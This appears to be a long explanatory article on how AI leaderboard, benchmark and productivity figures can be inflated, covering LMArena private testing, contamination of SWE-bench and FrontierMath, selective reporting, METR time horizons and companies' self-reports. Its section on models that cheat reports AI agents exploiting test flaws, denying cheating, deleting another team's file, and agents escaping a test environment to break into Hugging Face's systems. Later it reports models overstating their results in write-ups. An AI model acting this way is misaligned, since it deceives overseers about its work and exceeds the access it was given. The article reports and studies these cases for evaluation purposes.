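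The second was a live test. In March 2025, the researchers entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the Arena they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored between them. The researchers also entered two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models scored between those.

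LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the paper left out the margins of error, which were about ±27 and ±20 points for the identical copies. If these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would typically differ by about as much as these did. The difference still supports the researchers' argument, because a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from this noise. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to explain by luck alone, so some of it was probably real.

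LMArena estimated in a simulation that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table above, but it applies only to identical variants. When variants really differ, LMArena says that helping developers find their best model "is a good thing". The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about whether the larger part of the gain, which comes from real differences, is a problem.

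LMArena's figure is a much better estimate than 100 points of the advantage from luck alone. The full advantage over a developer who enters one model also depends on how much the variants differ, and the best public evidence on that is a single pair of Cohere models.

### Who knew about private testing

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere competes on the leaderboard and would gain if larger rivals lost an advantage. The paper discloses this and explains that the study began after Cohere noticed one of its models was appearing in few battles. The other authors came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the board.

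The Arena has an interest too, since its business depends on people trusting the ranking. According to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, the Arena sells evaluation services that use the same votes as the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues accuse the Arena of an unstated policy that favored a few developers. LMArena replies that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025. Those nine are weak evidence of equal access, because Cohere had entered no private variants before then and entered some of these specifically to study the practice. Cohere learned that others were testing several variants only in November 2024, when it contacted the organizers. The rules may have allowed every developer to test variants, but developers who knew how to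 use them had an advantage.

### Training on the Arena's data

Private testing also gives developers data, because they can record every request the Arena sends to models on their own servers. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In January 2025, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

To measure how much such data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the Arena. Another AI model judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

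| Training examples from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Reiter says the process can "double Arena scores", which is wrong because the win rate was measured on ArenaHard, a separate test. LMArena makes the same distinction and adds that no humans judged the answers.

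Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena rankings. That correlation comes from comparing existing models, and it might not hold if developers trained specifically for this kind of request. The MMLU scores don't settle whether the gain was a real improvement either, because a model could become much better at answering people's questions without learning any more facts. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena-like tests, and a developer with more private variants gets more of that data.

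LMArena also disputes the paper's account of who receives the data, but most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "open". LMArena objects to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gives 40.9%. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that are published under a more restrictive license. The two add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

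### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. But the version that reached second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not the one Meta had released. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that it was "optimized for conversation".

The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's model. In these, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized.

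Meta had partly disclosed this. In its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", and the model's name on the leaderboard ended in "Experimental". Meta told reporters that it experimented with many versions, but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard carried no warning that the result did not apply to the downloadable model.

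The Arena then tested the released version. It came 32nd, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Independent evidence also suggests that second place was too high for the released model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was then tracking, using an index that combines many benchmarks.

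This is the clearest known case of an Arena ranking that was actually inflated, not just open to inflation. Anyone who thought the second-place ranking applied to the model they could download was badly misled. How much the 27 private tests contributed to this is unknown. Meta may have chosen the experimental version because it scored best in those tests, but a model tuned to please voters could also have scored high on the first try.

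### What the Arena has changed

Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Llama 4 problem. A developer who wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Arena has also partly addressed the role of luck in scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that since September 18, 2025, a model tested anonymously before its release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it receives enough new votes. LMArena had originally proposed this tag only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The final rule is broader, but it requires only "enough" new votes instead of the 2,000 in the proposal.

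New votes remove the luck completely only if they replace the old ones. If a model starts with 10 lucky points from 3,000 votes and Arena adds 3,000 new votes to those, 5 of the lucky points remain on average. Arena now also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the margins of error. This should discourage readers from treating a lead of a few points as meaningful.

Private testing continues, and developers may still enter several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. A private test can end after as few as 1,000 votes, when luck affects the result more than it does after 3,000.

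### Publishing every submission

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish the score of every variant and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. The Arena has adopted neither proposal. LMArena replied that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

If all the scores were public, a reader could see, for example, that a developer's best model scored 1300 while its other nine averaged 1270, and could compare that average with a rival's. Developers might object that this would reveal unreleased products. The Arena could address most of that concern by listing the variants under code names and withholding the developer's name until the developer had released a model.

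Publishing only the number of variants tested would be a useful compromise. Readers could then use the table above to estimate how much luck raised the top score, though not how much real differences between the variants did.

Neither measure would stop a developer from choosing among variants before submitting any. It could run 50 of them through a test like ArenaHard on its own computers and submit only the one that scored highest. The Arena's records would then show a single submission. The developer would no longer benefit from picking the variant that got lucky in the Arena votes, but it would still have picked the one best suited to the Arena.

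### The four questions for Arena scores

Arena holds the record of votes, so developers cannot simply report a higher number, as they can with their own user counts. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data, but outsiders cannot see the private scores they would need to measure selection.

A developer can test another variant at little expense, because training a model usually produces several candidates and visitors to the site vote for free. But the benefit shrinks quickly. Going from one variant to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations to the expected best score, and the next 17 variants add less than 0.5. Fake votes are a separate risk. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulations that dishonest voters could raise a model's rank, and Arena has since begun removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

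Developers can choose which results appear on the leaderboard, because the scores of variants they never release stay private. They have even more freedom with benchmarks they run themselves.

The best way to check a high debut score is to recalculate the model's score using only votes cast after its release. Independent tests of the released version also help, but a model can do better on the Arena than elsewhere without its score being inflated, because people may like its answers for reasons that other benchmarks do not measure.

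## Benchmark scores published by developers

Developers run most benchmarks themselves and announce the results when they release a model, unlike on the Arena, where someone else scores the models they submit. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right, and readers tend to take it as a guide to how well the model would do on similar tasks it has never seen. A published score can be too high for several reasons, most of which do not involve lying.

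### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train their models on much of the public internet. If that training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident to any test whose questions are online.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI helped assemble in 2024. Each task comes from a bug report in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. Scores on it became a standard part of model announcements, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own and urged other developers to do the same.

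OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official fix and had it question each model over 15 turns to see whether the model would reveal details it could know only from training. All three did so for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the task's description and the official fix, down to the line numbers. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but it found the same problem in its own model and published examples of the conversations.

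This is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not show how many points contamination added. OpenAI first noticed signs of it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. The true effect could be smaller, because some of the solutions may have been good guesses, or larger, because contamination may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

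The benchmark also had flaws that lowered scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved consistently and found faulty tests or descriptions in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. A model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark might therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, and at that level a one-point gain could come from better programming or from memorizing more of the answers.

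OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where contamination seemed much milder. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some broken tasks inflate scores because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks.

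In total, the reviewers considered 34.1% of the tasks broken. The remaining broken tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, had other flaws, most of which should make good solutions fail. If no model could pass any of these tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Either many of these tasks were solvable after all, or the model knew or guessed requirements that the descriptions left out.

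### Early access to the questions

Keeping questions off the internet prevents accidental contamination, but the people who pay for a benchmark may still see them. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished math problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. It also has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was setting aside as a check.

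Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement. In a statement under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems.

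OpenAI could have inflated its FrontierMath score, but there is no public evidence that it broke that agreement. It could also have benefited without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. A promise about training would not necessarily rule that out.

The 50 held-back problems offer a partial check. If a model does much better on the other 250, it probably had help. But the check can detect only large effects. For a model that solves half of the problems, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

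√(0.25/250 + 0.25/50) ≈ 0.077,

or about 8 points. A gap of less than about 15 points could therefore easily be luck.

### Which benchmarks a developer mentions

Developers also choose which scores to publish. Baack and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks in 2025 model announcements were used by only one developer. Even the most popular, the 2025 AIME math competition, appeared in under half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. Someone comparing models from two developers may therefore find few tests that both reported.

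Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of beating the other on any given benchmark. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks, it can expect its model to win about ten of them. Publishing only those ten would make its model look consistently better, even though every score would be accurate.

Outsiders seldom know which scores a developer left out, so selective reporting is hard to prove. Baack and colleagues also looked only at the main announcements, and developers often publish longer lists of results in technical documents. Developers also write some of the tests. In the study's data, they had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, more than half of them dating from 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted ten benchmarks of its own. A company that designs a test can choose tasks its models are good at, but it may also design one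 because no suitable test exists.

Developers disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under headings such as "reasoning", which makes a good programming score look like evidence of a broader ability.

Doubts about a benchmark's quality don't seem to stop developers from using it. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after FutureHouse's report. But the exam was new in 2025, so its use would probably have grown anyway.

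### Tools, retries and effort

A model's score also depends on how the developer runs the test. Giving the model more tools, attempts or time to reason usually raises it. The main SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple programs with systems that try each task several times and review the results, so its maintainers also test all models with the same minimal program for a fairer comparison. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI changed the software that connects models to the test and the limits on how much text they could use. Comparing scores from before and after that change would make models seem to have improved more than they did.

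A high score may also be expensive to achieve. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark. That score showed what the system could do with a budget few customers would have.

Retries matter even more. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a certain task each time it tries. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 94%, and the chance that all four succeed is 6%. A business that needs the right answer every time would care most about the 6%, but a developer could accurately publish 94% or 50%, as long as it explained what it had counted.

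The gap is smaller for a more reliable model but does not disappear. A model with a 90% chance of success on each independent try succeeds four times in a row only about 66% of the time. A score based on single tries can therefore make a model look more dependable than it is.

### Models that cheat on the test

A model may also exploit a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, without being told to. This is a form of reward hacking. In January 2026, the developer IQuestLab released a programming model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, above the 80.9% that OpenAI gave as the record in February. But IQuestLab had used an outdated test environment in which the model could look up the official fixes. According to the technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developer repeated the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

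The flaw therefore inflated the score by 5.2 points, or 26 tasks. It was probably an honest mistake, because the project's page, IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, offers the complete record of the test runs for download, which a company trying to hide cheating would be unlikely to do.

Other tests have had much larger errors. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. One model's pass rate was five times its rate without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat and warning them of the consequences reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more when told not to.

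Earlier, similar audits had found far less cheating, in 0.3% of all attempts in one and 3.4% of successful attempts in another. The rate evidently depends on the models, the test conditions and how carefully the auditors look, so Dreadnode's figures do not apply to benchmarks in general. But several other researchers have found cheating too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of AI agents cheated in the first round, when they had no examples to copy. They had been told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, which is also how many benchmarks decide whether a task is solved.

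In the most extreme case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions the incident while reporting on a comparison of how often models cheat.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares AI models, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Each scenario is an ordinary task that an agent could complete by cheating, and Gray Swan keeps the details private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios are spread over 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five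 times.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios.

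These rates do not measure how much any benchmark score is inflated. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, and one of its examples is an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was using. But the large differences between models matter for rankings, because a flaw in a benchmark will probably help some models far more than others. The weaker company in the simple model gained in a similar way, because it could inflate its score more easily.

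### How to check a score

The most direct test for contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty, then give the model both sets. Suppose it scores 90% on the old set and 78% on the new one. If the difficulty matches, this suggests that contamination inflated the old score by 12 points. With 500 questions in each set, the margin of error is about 4.5 points. With 100, it is about 10, so the true inflation could be as little as 2 points.

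Matching the difficulty of the two sets is the hard part. One solution is to give both to people, or to an older model whose training ended before anyone wrote either set. If this comparison group scores 60% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones, the new set is probably about 5 points harder, which leaves about 7 points of inflation. The correction is rough because a question can be harder for one model than for another.

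Another method uses each model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. For example, a model with a cutoff in 2024 cannot have seen the 2025 AIME competition, while one trained in 2026 probably has. If a model does well on questions from before its cutoff and much worse on later ones, contamination is a likely cause. If the later questions were just harder, every model's score should fall at the same date rather than at its own cutoff. This method depends on the developer stating the cutoff accurately and disclosing whether it added newer material later in training.

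Hidden question sets, such as Gray Swan's, avoid the need to measure contamination afterwards, but they become less secure with use. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there. A developer could save them and work out the answers, just as developers can collect users' requests from the Arena. A contract can forbid this, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the developer complied.

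Finally, outsiders can run the tests themselves, as Epoch AI and the company Artificial Analysis do for many models, using their own settings. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks internet access and removes the parts of each project's history that contain the human solution, which would have avoided the flaw that inflated IQuestLab's score. Outside tests also stop a developer from choosing the most flattering settings or leaving out a bad result. They don't correct for contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers can recall them no matter who runs the test.

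### METR's time horizons

Many forecasts depend on METR's time horizon, which is based on tests that METR runs itself. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical article, quotes the AI Futures Project as calling the time horizon the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation in three steps. METR first records how long skilled people take to complete each task. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance reaches 50%. A simple curve of this kind is

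P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 5 hours and β is 1, the model completes 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is only an hour and a quarter. A five-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that the model can be trusted with five hours of human work.

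METR's time horizon estimates became very uncertain as models improved. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to complete them. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026).

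Cheating can greatly affect the time horizon. In its 2025 evaluations, METR counted an attempt as a failure if it found that the model had cheated. Suppose a model completes 40% of ten-hour tasks honestly and another 20% by cheating. With β equal to 1, its time horizon is 6.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 15 hours if it counts as success. METR's approach is more useful for most readers, but any cheating it misses still inflates the result. Counting cheating as failure may also understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task properly.

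METR published new estimates in November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Models did worse on some tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

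A developer has less influence over these figures than over its own announcements, but it can still influence them by training a model on tasks like METR's. Much of METR's evidence comes from programming tasks with automatic checks, and developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards for success. The resulting skill is real, but it may not extend to work where success is harder to check.

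Developers also control what METR can see and publish about unreleased models and internal research. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. The November time horizons are less exposed to this problem because they cover public models, which other evaluators can also test.

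### Could inflation explain the progress?

AI systems have improved quickly on outside tests and new tasks as well as on developers' published benchmarks, which is difficult to explain by score inflation alone. Published scores would still overstate the rate of progress if developers were getting better at inflating them, because the inflated share of each score would be growing.

If every time horizon were twice as long as it should be, models would appear to reach each level 3.6 months early at the growth rate METR currently measures, but that growth rate would still be correct. Inflation could explain all the growth only if it increased about tenfold every year, on tests that the developers do not run. Eventually, the models would be failing almost everything they appeared to pass, and METR's staff read enough of the attempts to notice.

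Forecasters who knew about these problems have still underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were already much too low. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability. It seemed to begin in 2024 with the release of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

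The evidence is strongest for programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. The exact rate of growth is also uncertain because it depends on which tasks an evaluator includes. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimates of the rate of progress rose a lot after an earlier update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

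Inflation therefore distorts score levels and rankings more than the direction of progress. An error of 5 points is small compared with a rise from 23% to 80% in eight months, but it can easily change which of two leading models ranks first.

### The four questions for benchmark scores

A developer that tests its own model has the model's answers and a log of how the model reached them. If the developer publishes both, as IQuestLab did, outsiders can look for cheating and grading errors, but they cannot rule out contamination, because a memorized answer can look just like one the model worked out.

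A developer can improve its published results without spending money by leaving out a bad benchmark, and contamination can also raise scores without any spending. Raising them through more attempts or longer reasoning takes computing power. Inflated scores are probably most likely to be exposed when a model is public, because anyone can test it. A developer may instead gain from a low score where a high one brings restrictions, as it could under the EU's AI Act, which uses benchmarks to help classify models with systemic risks.

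Developers can choose which results to announce and which settings to use. An outside evaluator that publishes results for every major model removes most of this freedom.

The best independent record is a score that an outsider obtains on questions written after the model's training ended. A company choosing a model to buy can do this on a small scale by testing each candidate on tasks from its own recent work. Fifty tasks would be too few to separate two similar models, but they might show that a model with an excellent published score is poor at the work the company needs.

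## Companies' reports of how much AI does their own work

If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of models can help build the next one sooner, and progress may accelerate without more staff. Forecasters therefore want to know how much of leading developers' work AI already does. Outsiders can test a finished model but cannot watch a company build it, so most of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports.

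### The 90% and the 45-fold increase

In its October 2026 filing for a public sale of shares, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its code in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported both figures in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

Anthropic's earlier essay *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code, the code its products and systems run on. Anthropic's leaders had already publicly put the figure at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experiments. If the share filing also uses a broader definition, part of the rise from 80% to 90% is only a change in what Anthropic counted.

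The essay put code per engineer in the second quarter at eight times the 2024 level. A jump from eight to 45 times in one quarter is surprisingly large. It could be real, because engineers now run many AI agents at once, but it could also depend on the kind of average used. Suppose nine engineers each contribute eight times the old amount and a tenth, who runs a large team of agents, contributes 378 times. The median would be eight and the mean would be 45. The essay describes its figure both as an average and as the output of "the typical engineer".

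The two newer figures are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of 45 units of code, the other 4.5 units would be several times what an engineer contributed in 2024. People probably aren't typing more code than they did then, so either Claude's share was closer to 98%, or much of the remainder is code that other software generated, which Anthropic says it does not count as Claude's.

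### Why the share of code is a weak measure

A team that starts using AI might triple the number of lines it writes but finish 10% more features.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written per month | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Lines written by AI | 0 | 27,000 |
| Finished features per month | 10 | 11 |

A team could truthfully report that AI writes 90% of its code and that output per programmer has tripled, even if its customers get only one more feature a month than before. Another team whose code is also 90% AI-written might have doubled the number of features it releases each month. The share of code written by AI would not distinguish the two teams.

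Much of the extra code may be work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had put them off, so they were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

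Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". There is no sign that it miscounted the lines of code. The figure is inflated only if readers treat lines of code as a measure of productivity, which Anthropic warns against in the essay.

Still, the number is not worthless. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Some of his colleagues disagree. A simple version of the argument treats research output as

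output = √(C × J),

where C is useful code and J is everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If J stays the same and C rises eightfold, output rises 2.8 times. If only a quarter of the new total is useful, C has merely doubled and output rises 1.4 times. The conclusion depends mostly on the quality of the code, which a count of lines leaves out.

A rise in researchers' output need not speed up AI progress by the same factor, since experiments also need computing power. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's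 *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' labor would be enough. So even if both accepted the poll's fourfold figure, Redwood would place Anthropic much closer to doubling its pace than Anthropic would.

### What happened to other programmers' output

Two studies from 2026 compare different measures of programmers' output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

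This is fairly good evidence that the developers were not submitting junk. But they knew their employer wanted more output, and they could split a large, sound pull request into two small ones, which would double the count without causing any reversals.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release. Releases may catch up later, and a release can contain more than it used to. Even so, anyone who used coding activity to estimate the growth in finished software would have greatly overestimated it.

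AI companies may turn code into results more efficiently than other firms do, but Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck there too.

### Claude's 26% of research and development

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that covers research as well as code. The company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development and does none of it fully autonomously. Claude at least collaborates with people on over 90% of the work, including that 26%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

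*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no people involved). At AL4, AI does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

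Claude is rating work that Claude helped do, and its ratings might overstate AI's contribution, especially if the records describe what the AI did in detail and contain little about what a person was thinking. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

Claude led under 1% of the work in February, so its share rose at least 26-fold in six months. This growth rate is also hard to interpret, because the share of tasks above a threshold can jump when their levels change only a little. If a quarter of all tasks had been just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement or a slightly more lenient grader could have raised them all to AL4. The average level across all tasks would show whether that happened.

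### Google DeepMind's two statements

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute.

That 88% is consistent with Anthropic's 90%. If an engineer tells an AI what to build and corrects it once, AI has written the code and a person has steered the change, so one company could report both figures for the same work.

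Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to say something different in an interview published on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

Both statements can be true. Suppose a lab gains ten points a year on its index. The next ten points are harder, and in a year its staff would gain only seven alone but gain ten with AI. AI is then a major factor in the gains, but the rate of progress has not changed. Releases can also come faster while progress stays steady, if each release is a smaller step.

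The two accounts differ in emphasis. In October, Google credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment, while an interviewer seven weeks later heard much more about AI's contribution. The October statement is better evidence on whether progress has accelerated because it refers to a measured trend, but Google keeps the index used to measure it, and outsiders cannot recalculate it.

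### Giving AI a research problem

Outsiders can test whether models can do research, even if they can't see how much of it the models do inside a company. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2.

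Both models' write-ups overstated their results. A company that let AI agents summarize their own contributions could therefore inflate its figures without anyone intending to. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem, and they already had information about the human method, so their results are less informative about models' ability to invent.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from research that was not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the research's original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model working with different software failed in similar ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), some of the researchers recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards. However,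 the original authors may have preferred their own approach to the question, and two papers are a small sample.

Anthropic got a much better result in its own demonstration in April 2026, when it had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

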